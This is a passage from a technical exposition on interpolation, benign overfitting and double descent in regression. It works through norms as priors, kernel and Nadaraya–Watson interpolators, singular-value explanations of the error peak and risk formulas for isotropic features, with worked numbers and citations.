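*Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* compares Legendre and monomial features on a straight-line target with ten training points and noise of variance 0.0001. With Legendre features, the test error spikes when the number of features reaches ten, then decays as more are added. With monomials, the error does not follow this pattern. Since the two models can represent the same functions at every degree, the difference must come from the norm. A double-descent curve for "polynomial regression" therefore depends on the basis and its scaling as well as on the class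 of functions.

An analyst can also put the preference for simple polynomials into the penalty. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) fits a polynomial of degree 150 with the penalty Σ 2^j α_j², where α_j is the coefficient of t^j. The model fits two smooth functions reasonably well and can also fit pure noise perfectly. The penalty halves the prior variance of the coefficient with each extra degree. It equals the ordinary squared norm for the features (t/√2)^j, so the analyst could get the same model by using the ordinary norm and changing the units of the input, dividing t by √2 before taking powers.

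### The training algorithm sets a prior too

Gradient descent from zero reaches the minimum-norm fit, but a different starting point or step rule can lead to another exact fit. Suppose that training starts at θ₀ and multiplies each gradient by a fixed, positive definite matrix D, called a preconditioner. Every step is then D times a combination of the training feature vectors. If the step size is small enough for training to converge, it ends at

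θ₀ + DXᵀ(XDXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xθ₀).

This is the noiseless posterior mean for a Gaussian prior with mean θ₀ and covariance D. The starting point acts as the prior mean, and when D is diagonal, each parameter's step size acts as its prior variance. In the example with x = (2, 1) and y = 5, starting at zero and making the second parameter's steps 16 times as large gives (0.5, 4), the same fit as multiplying the second feature by 4.

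Popular training algorithms such as AdaGrad and Adam are adaptive: they change D during training in response to past gradients. Because these gradients depend on the labels, no single Gaussian prior chosen in advance describes such algorithms. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (Shah, Basu and colleagues, 2020) proves that, with suitable step sizes, adaptive methods all converge to solutions with the same component in the span of the training feature vectors. The component outside this span depends on the starting point and the sequence of preconditioners. A ridge penalty removes this dependence, since the penalised problem has only one solution and all these methods reach it.

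Shah and colleagues also compared the methods on synthetic Gaussian data with 50 parameters. With 10 training examples, gradient descent had a test error of 81.56 and a diagonal version of AdaGrad had 76.94. With 40 examples, gradient descent did better, with 18.62 against AdaGrad's 19.56. A version of AdaGrad confined to the span of the data scored 81.65 and 18.65, close to gradient descent, as the theorem predicts. The choice of algorithm affected the test error, but the figures are averages over five starting points on a single dataset, so they don't establish which algorithm is better in general.

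The scale of the features explains a larger gap in classification accuracy in another of their experiments. The labels were +1 or −1, and the first feature was the label multiplied by a small number ℓ. The other features were two constants and several indicators, each nonzero for only one training example. Only the first feature helped classify new examples, but its small scale gave it a small prior variance. With 10 training examples and ℓ = 1/32, gradient descent classified 63% of test examples correctly, compared with 91% for Adam and 100% for a variant of AdaGrad. Adaptive methods take larger steps for parameters with small gradients, which counteracts the small scale of the useful feature. Adam's advantage disappeared with 50 training examples and ℓ = 1/8, where gradient descent reached 91% and Adam 89%.

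The AdaGrad variant achieved its perfect score with parameters far from the minimum-norm solution, about 47,000 away when ℓ = 1/32. A preference for small parameters was a bad assumption in these coordinates.

### Two Bayesian accounts of large models

Some statisticians have used the link between norms and priors to argue that overparameterised models need no new theory. Polson and Sokolov present double descent as a consequence of the prior an analyst places on each model's parameters. Bayesian model comparison usually prefers smaller models because a large one spreads its prior probability over many possible datasets. Polson and Sokolov point out that a large model can still predict well, since its accuracy depends on the prior over its parameters and not on their number.

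Their demonstration fits Legendre polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to 20 observations of sin(5x) with noise of standard deviation 0.3. Degree 5 is the best of the smaller models, the fit oscillates wildly around degree 20, and degree 50 does better than degree 20. They conclude that an analyst can skip the search for the right degree and "just over-parametrise and get a good model for free". But they compare degree 50 only with the peak in error around degree 20, and an analyst who searched would have chosen degree 5. The Legendre basis also helps the degree-50 fit. In the usual scaling, the polynomial of degree j has an average square of 1/(2j + 1), so minimising the norm slightly favours low degrees, which suits a smooth target.

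Their formal definition of Bayesian double descent raises a harder problem. It takes the posterior mean within each model, averages its squared parameter error over targets drawn from that model's prior, and requires this error to fall again beyond n parameters. Suppose that a larger model keeps the smaller one's prior and adds an independent parameter. Its error is then at least as large as the smaller model's. An analyst who knew the extra parameter could subtract its contribution from the labels and recover the smaller problem, and extra information cannot increase the expected error of a posterior mean. The error can therefore fall only if the prior on the existing parameters changes as new ones are added, or if the new ones are correlated with them. This argument does not apply to the Legendre simulation, because the simulation uses a fixed target and an estimator that treats noisy labels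 as exact.

Wilson argues more broadly that benign overfitting and double descent are neither unique to neural networks nor mysterious. The central idea is a "soft inductive bias", a preference among solutions that rules none of them out. An analyst can then use a very flexible model, as long as it favours simple solutions among those that fit the data. Minimum-norm interpolation has this form, but Wilson does not think every norm expresses a good preference. In a well-known textbook, Bayesian model comparison selects a polynomial of intermediate degree, and Wilson attributes this to a "bad prior" that gives all coefficients the same variance. If the variances were smaller for higher-degree terms, the comparison could favour an arbitrarily high degree.

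In one experiment, a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty that increases with degree matched or outperformed both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial on three targets, for all training sets of 10 to 100 examples. This is good evidence that a suitable prior helps. However, a degree-15 polynomial has only 16 coefficients, so most of these training sets had more examples than parameters.

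Wilson's linear demonstration of double descent has a different weakness because, as in the constant-signal example, every new feature adds information that suits the prior. Each feature is the label plus independent noise of variance 1. Averaging d features gives the label with an error variance of 1/d, and the minimum norm favours equal weights like these. Wilson explains the second descent partly by the signal spreading over more parameters, so the data strongly determine fewer of them. With isotropic features and a fixed target, the same spreading is signal bleed, and it drives the error towards the null risk.

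To make the argument formal, Wilson uses a bound that applies to any countable set of models. If each model h has a prior probability P(h), fixed before the data arrive, and the loss lies in a range of width Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ√[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)].

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. With 10,000 examples, Δ = 1 and δ = 0.05, a model that fits perfectly and has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ has an expected loss of at most 0.19. For a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the bound rises to 0.59.

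This bound can guarantee that an interpolator predicts fairly well, but not that fitting noise is harmless. It holds for fixed inputs as well as random ones, so if the noise is bounded, the fresh-label argument of Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin applies. An interpolator has zero training loss, but its squared error on new labels at the training inputs is about 2σ², so the second term of the bound must be at least about 2σ² with high probability, whatever the prior. The best possible error is σ², so the bound can never guarantee an excess risk much below σ². Wilson uses "benign overfitting" in a weaker sense that is compatible with the bound, for models that can fit pure noise but still predict well on structured data.

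## What does interpolating between training outputs assume about the target?

The minimum-norm prediction has a second form, in which no parameters appear. Since θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, the prediction at a new input x is

xᵀθ̂ = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y,

where K = XXᵀ holds the inner products between training examples and k(x) holds the inner products between x and each of them. A kernel, the similarity function introduced earlier, can supply all of these numbers directly, even when there are infinitely many features. The prediction is then a weighted combination of the training outputs. The weights, K⁻¹k(x), depend on the inputs but not on the labels. At a training input they are 1 for that example and 0 for the others.

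In the example with x = (2, 1) and y = 5, K is 5, and the new input (1, 0) has an inner product of 2 with the training input. The label gets a weight of 2/5, so the prediction is 2, as before. A preference for small parameters is therefore also an assumption about how outputs at different inputs are related, and we can compare it with rules stated in terms of outputs rather than parameters.

### A prior on functions

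If the parameters are independent Gaussians with variance τ², any finite set of outputs f(x) = xᵀθ is jointly Gaussian, with covariance τ²K(x, x′) between f(x) and f(x′), so f is by definition a Gaussian process. Given noiseless labels, its posterior mean is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y and its posterior variance is τ²[K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)]. Liang and Rakhlin (2018), in *Just Interpolate*, point out that Bayesian statisticians were using the ridge version of this posterior mean under the name "kriging" long before the recent interest in interpolation.

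A small example has inputs 0, 1 and 2 with labels 1, 3 and 2, and uses the Laplace kernel K(t, t′) = exp(−κ|t − t′|), whose bandwidth is 1/κ. With κ = 1, the similarities between the new input 0.5 and the three training inputs are 0.607, 0.607 and 0.223. Multiplying by K⁻¹ turns these into weights of 0.443, 0.443 and 0, so the prediction is 0.443 × (1 + 3) = 1.77. The third example gets no weight because, under this kernel, it adds no information about the output at 0.5 once the output at 1 is known. The weights sum to 0.887 rather than 1, which pulls the prediction towards the prior mean of zero.

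| κ | Prediction at 0.5 | Prediction at 1.5 | Prediction at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 2.22 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

With κ = 0.1, the fit is almost a pair of straight lines joining the labels. With κ = 10, it is nearly zero except for a narrow peak at each training input. Both shapes follow from the squared norm for this kernel, which Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) write in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* as the integral of f′(t)² + κ²f(t)². A large κ mainly penalises the size of the function, so the fit returns to zero away from the training inputs. As κ falls to zero, the penalty on slope dominates, and the flattest way to join two points is a straight line. Having small parameters in this infinite feature space therefore means having small values and small slopes, with κ setting their relative weight.

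### Interpolating on smoothness alone

A different kind of rule assumes only that similar inputs have similar outputs. This is the output-interpolation prior. Write q for the number of input coordinates, since d counts features and even one coordinate can have infinitely many. The usual formal version is Hölder smoothness of order β: for some constant L and 0 < β ≤ 1,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖^β.

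With β = 1, this limits how steep the function can be. For β between 1 and 2, the analogous condition limits how fast the function departs from its tangent plane.

Simplicial interpolation extends joining the dots to inputs with any number of dimensions, q. It divides the region spanned by the training inputs into simplices (intervals in one dimension, triangles in two) with a training input at every corner. Inside each simplex, it predicts with the linear function that matches the labels at the q + 1 corners. The weights on those labels are never negative and always sum to 1, so the predictions are not pulled towards zero.

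If the new input is equally likely to be anywhere in its simplex, each squared weight averages 2/((q + 1)(q + 2)). Summing over the q + 1 corners gives a noise contribution of 2σ²/(q + 2) to the excess risk. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra prove that this is also an upper bound on the total excess risk as n grows, for inputs spread uniformly over a polytope and a smooth target. The bound is two thirds of the noise variance in one dimension and about 2% of it in 100 dimensions. Copying the label of the nearest training input has an excess risk of about σ² in any dimension. The excess risk of simplicial interpolation therefore doesn't fall to zero in a fixed dimension, but it is smaller in higher dimensions because the method averages more labels.

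### Passing through the noise in narrow spikes

An exact fit can do better than this by averaging over many more neighbours. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator predicts a weighted average of the training labels within a distance h of the new input. *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* (Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov, 2018) weights a label at distance r by (r/h)^(−a). This weight grows without bound as r approaches zero, so the prediction near a training input tends to that input's label, including its noise.

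Suppose the inputs are evenly spaced on a line, with 50 neighbours within h on each side, and a = 0.4. One label is wrong by 1 and the rest are correct. Halfway between that input and the next, the wrong label has only about 4% of the weight, so the prediction is off by about 0.04, whereas linear interpolation would be off by 0.5. The prediction would be off by 0.5 or more only if the new input were within a few millionths of h of the mislabelled one.

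The proof bounds the two parts of the error separately.

- The labels in the average come from within a distance h, so the squared bias is at most L²h^(2β) when β ≤ 1.
- Roughly nh^q examples share the weight, so the variance is at most a constant times σ²/(nh^q). This step needs a < q/2, which keeps the average squared weight finite despite the singularity.

Choosing h = n^(−1/(2β+q)) balances the two and gives an excess risk of order

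n^(−2β/(2β+q)).

No method, interpolating or not, can improve on this rate for the whole class of targets. The theorem covers β up to 2 and assumes that the input density lies between two positive constants. For β > 1, the density must also be smooth. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra reach the same rate for β ≤ 1 by using the k nearest neighbours, where k grows with n, instead of all neighbours within a fixed distance.

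The result also resolves the puzzle raised by the fresh-label argument. The excess error at the training inputs is still σ², but a new input is almost never close enough to a training input to be affected.

The cut-off at h limits how far the average reaches, so the exponent in the weights does not need exact tuning. *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir, 2025) analyses classification without the cut-off, when a fraction p of the labels have been flipped and every example has weight r^(−b). The i-th nearest neighbour then has a weight roughly proportional to i^(−b/q). If b > q, these weights have a finite sum, so a limited number of neighbours decide each prediction and some of the label noise always affects the predictions, though the error is small when p is small. If b < q, the many distant examples outweigh the near ones, and for some targets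 the error stays above a constant however few labels are wrong. If b = q, the error goes to zero as n grows, as Luc Devroye and co-authors had proved in 1998.

Spikes can still cause errors at individual inputs, because the guarantee is only for the average error. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra show that if label noise is present everywhere, an interpolating classifier whose average error approaches the optimum still has misclassified points near every input once n is large. They suggest this as one source of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a model misclassifies after a tiny change.

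### Why Laplace-kernel fits stay noisy

The minimum-norm fit with a Laplace kernel is also a weighted combination of training outputs, and its norm also favours smooth functions, but the guarantee does not hold for it. In *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) consider a smooth target that is not identically zero, inputs in a ball of fixed odd dimension q, and noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability. They show that, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, the excess risk exceeds a positive constant for all bandwidths simultaneously, so choosing the bandwidth after seeing the data does not bring it below that constant.

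In one dimension, we can calculate the excess risk directly for evenly spaced inputs, a constant target of 1 and a noise variance of 1. As in the three-point example, only the two neighbouring labels affect a prediction, so the excess risk depends only on κ times the spacing.

| κ × spacing | From noise | From shrinking towards zero | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
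| 1 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

More examples reduce the spacing but do not change the values in the table. Even with the best choice of κ, the excess risk stays at about 0.50 for any large n, whereas averaging all the labels would reduce it to 1/n.

Rakhlin and Zhai's proof covers every bandwidth by treating the two ends of this trade-off separately. Neighbouring inputs in q dimensions are typically about n^(−1/q) apart. If the bandwidth is at least of that order, the fit still differs from the target by exactly 1 at every training input. Its norm limits its derivatives, so it cannot return to the target over a distance much shorter than the gap between neighbours. Most training inputs therefore each sit in a small ball, with a volume of order 1/n, where the error is substantial. There are about n of these small balls, so their total error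 does not shrink as n grows. If the bandwidth is much smaller than the gaps, the fit falls back towards zero between the training inputs. Its average square over the ball is then at most two thirds of the target's, so the error is at least a fixed fraction of the target's size.

Later work removed most of the special conditions. Buchholz (2022), in *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, extended the result to even dimensions and to kernels whose norm measures derivatives up to order s, for s between q/2 and 3q/4. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) covers inputs in a fixed arrangement and a broad class of kernels that depend only on x − x′, again at any bandwidth. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, prove that even an inexact fit fails if its training error is below the noise level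 by a fixed fraction and its norm is within a constant factor of the minimum-norm fit's. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, prove a similar result for exact fits under norms that are not built from squares and that no kernel can represent.

With a suitable penalty, ridge regression with these same kernels converges to the target, so the smoothness assumption is not the problem here. Ridge regression is also the estimator that follows from the Gaussian prior when the labels are noisy.

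### High-dimensional inputs supply a hidden penalty

The constant in Rakhlin and Zhai's bound depends on q, and the picture changes when q grows with n. Liang and Rakhlin study kernels of the form h(xᵀx′/q), where h is smooth and curved, with q proportional to n. If the input coordinates are nearly independent, two different inputs are almost orthogonal, so xᵀx′/q is close to zero. For an input paired with itself, the same quantity is close to a constant t, the average variance of the coordinates. A straight line through h(0) with slope h′(0) is therefore accurate for every entry of K except those on the diagonal, which exceed it by

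γ = h(t) − h(0) − h′(0)t.

For h(u) = exp(u) and t = 1, the diagonal entries are 2.718 and the straight line gives 2, so γ is 0.718. The kernel matrix is close to that of a linear model plus γ times the identity, and a ridge penalty also adds a multiple of the identity to K. The fit therefore reproduces every noisy label but behaves like a penalised linear regression at new inputs. A linear kernel has no curvature, so γ = 0 and the fit is not regularised in this way.

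The curvature keeps the variance small only if the data are favourable. Liang and Rakhlin bound the variance by a sum over the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/q. This sum is small when γ is large enough relative to those eigenvalues. They note that the variance itself remains large for isotropic Gaussian inputs. As with any ridge penalty, a larger γ reduces the variance but can increase the bias.

Their bound on the bias is harder to use because it is proportional to the target's squared kernel norm. For a linear target wᵀx, this is q‖w‖²/h′(0). If the norm stays fixed while q grows, ‖w‖² must shrink in proportion to 1/q, and the target becomes so flat that a constant would also predict it well. The result is therefore better evidence that the noise can be harmless than that the fit learns much about the target.

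They also tested the idea on MNIST, training a Gaussian kernel to distinguish each of the 45 pairs of digits, with 784 pixels per image and about 10,000 examples per pair. For all 45 pairs, the exact fit had a lower squared error on test images than fits with ridge penalties of 0.1 and 1. Interpolation therefore worked on real data, but the labels contained very little noise.

Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2019), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants*, allow the dimension to grow more slowly than n. If n lies between q^j and q^(j+1) for a whole number j, their bound on the variance is a constant times

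q^j/n + n/q^(j+1).

With n = 1,000,000 examples and the constant left out, this bound is about 0.02 for q = 10,000, about 1 for q = 1,000 and about 0.13 for q = 251. The bound is poor whenever n is close to a power of q, and simulations with 5,000 examples had peaks in variance where it predicts them. Its best values also get worse as q shrinks relative to n, which agrees with the failure in fixed dimension. The target must meet an even stricter condition than a bounded kernel norm, so here too the variance is the informative part.

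### Which targets each prior covers, and at what price

The smoothness prior covers a very large class of targets, and the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension. Ignoring constants, bringing n^(−2β/(2β+q)) down to 0.01 with β = 1 takes 1,000 examples in one dimension, 10¹² in ten and 10¹⁰² in a hundred. With β = 2, it takes 10⁷ examples in ten dimensions and 10⁵² in a hundred. Since the rate is the best possible, only a stronger assumption about the target can reduce these numbers. Simplicial interpolation in 100 dimensions adds error of only 2% of the noise variance once the simplices are small, but the number of examples needed to fill a region with small simplices also grows exponentially with the dimension.

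Interpolating with common kernels requires a stronger assumption when the dimension is high. *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (Donhauser, Wu and Yang, 2021) shows that kernels which treat all directions alike can then learn a target only if it is a low-degree polynomial. The conservation law for learnability suggests why, since n examples can fully determine at most n independent functions. With 100 input coordinates, a polynomial has 101 coefficients if its degree is at most one, 5,151 if at most two, and 176,851 if at most three. Ten thousand examples could therefore be enough for a quadratic but not for a general cubic, whereas relying on the smoothness prior alone would require 10⁵² examples.

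The two priors lead to the same predictions in one dimension, where the Laplace-kernel fit becomes simplicial interpolation as κ falls to zero. Haas and colleagues bring the minimum-norm fit close to local averaging in any fixed dimension by adding a second kernel to a smooth one. The second kernel has a small height ρ and a bandwidth far smaller than the gaps between training inputs, so it adds ρ to the diagonal of K and almost nothing elsewhere. At new inputs, the fit is therefore close to ridge regression with the smooth kernel. At each training input, a narrow spike makes up the difference between the ridge prediction and the label. If ρ and the bandwidth shrink at suitable rates, the interpolator's excess risk for a target with s derivatives falls as n^(−2s/(2s+q)), up to a logarithmic factor. Singular weights achieve the same exponent for smoothness β = s. As a Gaussian process prior,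 the combined kernel describes the target as a smooth function plus a small, very rough one, and the rough part absorbs the label noise.

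## Why does the test error peak when parameters equal examples and then fall?

A model needs far more features than examples to absorb noise in narrow spikes. When the number of parameters d equals the number of examples n, there is normally only one exact fit, so minimising the norm makes no difference, and the parameters must take whatever values reproduce every noisy label. These values are often very large, which produces the peak in double descent. Wilson traces the peak back at least to the physicist Manfred Opper, about three decades before the machine-learning work that made it famous.

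### Directions that the data barely cover

Suppose the first feature equals 1 in both of two training examples, the second equals 0 in one and 0.1 in the other, and noise raises the second example's label by 0.1. A model with only the first feature gives both examples the same prediction, so least squares averages the labels and the noise shifts the parameter by 0.05. With both features, the model fits both labels exactly. The noise adds 0.1 to the difference between the labels, and the inputs differ only by 0.1 in the second feature, so the second parameter shifts by 1. If a third feature equals 1 in the first example and −1 in the second, the inputs differ much more, and the minimum-norm solution fits the same noise with parameter shifts of about 0.05, 0.005 and −0.05.

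| Features in the model | Squared shift caused by the noise | Smallest singular value of X |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0025 | 1.41 |
| Two | 1 | 0.07 |
| Three | 0.005 | 1.41 |

The last column explains the one before it. Any data matrix is a sum of terms s_k u_k v_kᵀ, where the v_k are perpendicular unit vectors in parameter space, the u_k are perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per example, and the singular value s_k > 0 measures how much the training inputs vary along v_k. In these terms the fit is

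θ̂ = Σ (u_kᵀy / s_k) v_k.

Label noise of variance σ² therefore causes an error of variance σ²/s_k² along v_k. A singular value of 0.07 multiplies the noise variance by about 200. The noise causes no error along directions in the null space, because the fit has no component there.

The dip in the smallest singular value at d = n is general. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) derives it from a standard theorem about matrices. When d ≤ n, the smallest singular value is the smallest length of Xw over all unit parameter vectors w. An extra feature allows more choices of w without removing any, so this minimum falls or stays the same. When d ≥ n, the smallest singular value is the smallest length of Xᵀu over all unit vectors u. An extra feature adds an entry to Xᵀu, which cannot make it shorter, so this minimum rises or stays the same.

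With independent standard Gaussian features and d > n, the smallest singular value is roughly √d − √n. For n = 100, this is about 1 at d = 121 and 10 at d = 400. Advani and Saxe calculate in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) that the peak grows as training continues, because gradient descent takes longest to fit the directions with small singular values.

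The average damage has an exact formula in the Gaussian case. To absorb an error in one label without disturbing the other predictions, the parameters must move along the part of that example's feature vector that is perpendicular to all the other examples. If this part has length ℓ, one unit of noise requires a shift of length 1/ℓ. The other n − 1 examples take up n − 1 dimensions, which leaves d − n + 1 for the perpendicular part. At d = n only one is left, and ℓ is often tiny. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, use the known distribution of ℓ² to show that 1/ℓ² averages 1/(d − n − 1), or infinity when d is n or n + 1. Summing over the examples gives

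variance = σ² n/(d − n − 1).

With n = 100, this is 11σ² at d = 110, about σ² at d = 200 and 0.11σ² at d = 1,000.

### Can better features avoid the peak?

Mostly they cannot. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proves that for d ≥ n the average variance is at least

σ² n/(d + 1 − n).

The result needs independent examples, a feature matrix that has full rank with probability one, and an invertible, finite matrix E[xxᵀ]. The features need not be independent or Gaussian, so if the inputs have a probability density, the result covers polynomial features and the outputs of many random deep networks. With 100 examples, the variance is at least 100σ² at d = 100 for any features that meet these conditions. Bringing it below 0.01σ² takes more than 10,000 features. Any theory in which fitting noise adds almost nothing to the test error must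 therefore assume far more parameters than examples.

An analyst who can choose the training inputs can avoid the peak in test error. McKelvey uses 10 evenly spaced inputs and 30 sinusoids. If the sinusoids enter the model in order of frequency, the first ten are nearly dependent on the training points, so the smallest singular value is tiny at d = 10. If every third frequency enters first, the first ten are orthogonal on those points and all the singular values are equal. By the argument above, adding the remaining twenty sinusoids cannot lower the smallest singular value. The full model is the same either way, but the smallest singular value dips only with the first ordering.

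Some data produce more than one peak. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies training sets in which some examples do not vary along some directions. Part of the data matrix can then become square before or after the whole does. Suppose half the n examples come from each of two sources, and 45% of the d directions vary only in the first source, 10% only in the second and 10% in both. The paper's rule puts one peak at d = 1.11n, where the number of directions covered only by the first source equals its n/2 examples, and another at d = 2.5n, where the number of directions covered by the second source, including the shared ones, equals its n/2 examples.

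They also found two peaks in a more realistic case, where they pooled 9,920 real gene-expression profiles with 9,920 generated by a neural network, though they simulated the labels. They conjecture that only the peak at d = n remains when every example varies in every direction, and their simulations are consistent with this.

### Removing the peak from real data

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, tested the singular-value explanation on ordinary tabular data. They fitted linear regressions to California house prices, diabetes progression and national life expectancy figures from the World Health Organization. They kept the number of features fixed and varied the number of training examples. Test error spiked on all three datasets when the two numbers were equal.

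Their analysis writes the noise part of the prediction error at a new input x as

Σ (1/s_k)(xᵀv_k)(u_kᵀe),

where e holds the errors that the best linear model makes on the training labels. A term is large only if all three factors are: the training inputs barely vary along v_k, the new input has a sizeable component there, and the best model's errors line up with u_k. The version that ICLR Blogposts hosts, on a site of the machine-learning conference ICLR, shows what happened when they removed each factor in turn.

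- They set all singular values below a cutoff to zero.
- They projected the test inputs onto the directions in which the training inputs vary most.
- They replaced every label with the prediction of a linear model fitted to the whole dataset, so that a linear model could fit the labels perfectly.

The first two changes shrank or removed the peak, depending on the cutoff, and the third removed it. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because each change alters only one factor. The third change also shows that the peak does not require random noise. A curved relationship or a missing feature also leaves errors in e, and the fit magnifies them in the same way.

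We can learn less about large models from the experiments. The housing data have only 8 features and the diabetes data 10, so the overparameterised ends of those curves come from models fitted to fewer than ten examples.

Setting small singular values to zero is a form of regularisation that removes the peak, as does a well-tuned ridge penalty. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping and stochastic gradient descent have a similar effect, which may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find a peak.

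### The risk curve for isotropic features

Past the peak, the error on the housing and diabetes data fell to a low level, but the error on the WHO data stayed high. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to bias. Hastie and colleagues calculate how bias and variance combine for isotropic features. Let n and d grow with a fixed ratio γ = d/n, and let r² = ‖θ*‖². The excess risk then approaches

- σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1
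- r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Below γ = 1 there is no bias, because without noise least squares would recover the target exactly. Above γ = 1, the first term is the lost fraction, 1 − n/d, of the squared signal, and the second is the limit of the Gaussian variance formula. The table uses r² = 4 and σ² = 1, so the null risk is 4.

| γ = d/n | Bias | Variance | Excess risk | Squared length of the fit |
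|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 4.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10.00 | 10.36 | 13.64 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 0.11 | 3.71 | 0.51 |

Past the peak, the error is lowest where the derivative r²/γ² − σ²/(γ − 1)² is zero. This happens at γ = r/(r − σ), which is 2 here, and the excess risk there is r² − (r − σ)², which is 3. As γ increases further, the error rises back towards the null risk.

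The last column shows why the variance falls. As γ grows, the fit can match the same labels with a shorter parameter vector by spreading it over more features. The vector shrinks towards zero, and so do the predictions. The second descent takes the error from 10.36 to 3, which is only a quarter below the error of a model that always predicts zero and 27 times the error at γ = 0.1.

When the signal is no stronger than the noise (r² ≤ σ²), the excess risk keeps falling as γ increases past the peak but never drops below the null risk. With r² = σ² = 1, the null risk is 1, and the excess risk is 1.5 at γ = 2 and 1.01 at γ = 10. A falling curve is therefore not evidence of good prediction unless we also know the null risk.

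Collecting more data can also make the fit worse. For 200 features and the values in the table, the excess risk is about 3 with 100 examples, about 10 with 182, and 1 with 400.

### When the second descent goes lower

In these formulas the model always contains every relevant feature. In practice, a small model leaves some out, and a larger one may predict better because it includes them. Belkin and colleagues analyse this case with a fixed pool of independent Gaussian features, of which the analyst uses d. Let a be the squared length of the target's parameters on the chosen features and b the squared length on the rest. The omitted features are independent of the chosen ones, so their contribution to the labels acts as extra noise of variance b. The expected squared error on new labels, including their own noise, is

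- (b + σ²)(1 + d/(n − d − 1)) for d ≤ n − 2
- a(1 − n/d) + (b + σ²)(1 + n/(d − n − 1)) for d ≥ n + 2.

Their illustration has 100 features, 40 examples, a total squared signal of 1 and σ² = 0.04, so always predicting zero gives an error of 1.04. The table gives the formula's values when the analyst adds features at random and when they somehow know the features' relevance and add the strongest first. In the second case, the squared parameters fall as 1/j².

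| Features used | Added at random | Most relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 3.21 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 3.04 | 0.45 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When features are chosen at random, the best model uses all 100, and no model with fewer features than examples beats predicting zero. Each feature is too weak to offset the variance it adds until the model is well past the peak. When features are added in order of relevance, the best model uses the first 14, which carry 96% of the signal. The error still descends a second time, to about 0.44 near d = 54, but that is nearly four times the error with 14 features.

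Both columns end at 0.67 because the full model does not depend on the order. The random column has its minimum there only because its smaller models are so poor. Belkin and colleagues similarly conclude that using every feature makes sense when features are plentiful and nobody knows which ones matter, but that a scientist who can pick out the important ones should do so.

They also give an example with no label noise, in which the features are sinusoids and the analyst uses a random subset of them. The error still diverges at d = n, because the omitted sinusoids act as noise.

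Hastie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by assuming that the fraction of the signal missing from the model falls as (1 + γ)^(−a), where the exponent a now sets how quickly new features capture the signal. If r² > σ² and a is at most 1 + σ²/r², the lowest error overall lies past the peak. But the gain can be small. With r² = 4, σ² = 1 and a = 1, the minimum given by their formula is near γ = 6, where the excess risk is 3.74, compared with a null risk of 4. With a = 5, a few features capture most of the signal, and the minimum is about 1.9 near γ = 0.4, well before the peak.

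The error can keep falling if new features repeat information about the target. In another model from the same work, the label depends on a few hidden variables (20 in the simulations), and every feature is a noisy combination of them. As with Wilson's noisy copies of the label, adding features averages out the noise, so the error falls for all γ > 1 and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. These features are not isotropic, and the target lies along the directions in which they vary most.

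### The peak does not mark the right model size

The test error peaks where the number of fitted parameters equals the number of examples, which divides models that cannot fit the data exactly from models that can. In *Understanding overfitting peaks in generalization error*, Mitra (2019) varies three numbers separately: the examples, the parameters of the true relationship and the parameters of the fitted model. When there is little noise, good prediction begins where the number of fitted parameters equals the number of true ones, which can be on either side of the peak. Mitra therefore argues that the peak is not the border between a classical regime and a modern one in which large models predict well.

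For example, suppose in the Gaussian formula above that 200 features matter equally, the total squared signal is 1 and σ² = 0.01. With 400 training examples, the error is 0.68 when the model has 100 of these features and 0.02 when it has all 200. Adding irrelevant features then raises the error to infinity at d = 400. Beyond that point the error falls again, but only to about 0.20, near d = 444, before rising once more.

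With 100 examples, the error peaks at d = 100 and then falls until the model is complete at d = 200. The error is still 0.52 there because 100 examples recover only half of the squared signal along 200 equally important directions. Mitra's simulations reach errors close to zero past the peak, but they use sparse targets and minimise the sum of the parameters' absolute values instead of their Euclidean norm.

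## When does fitting the noise do little harm?

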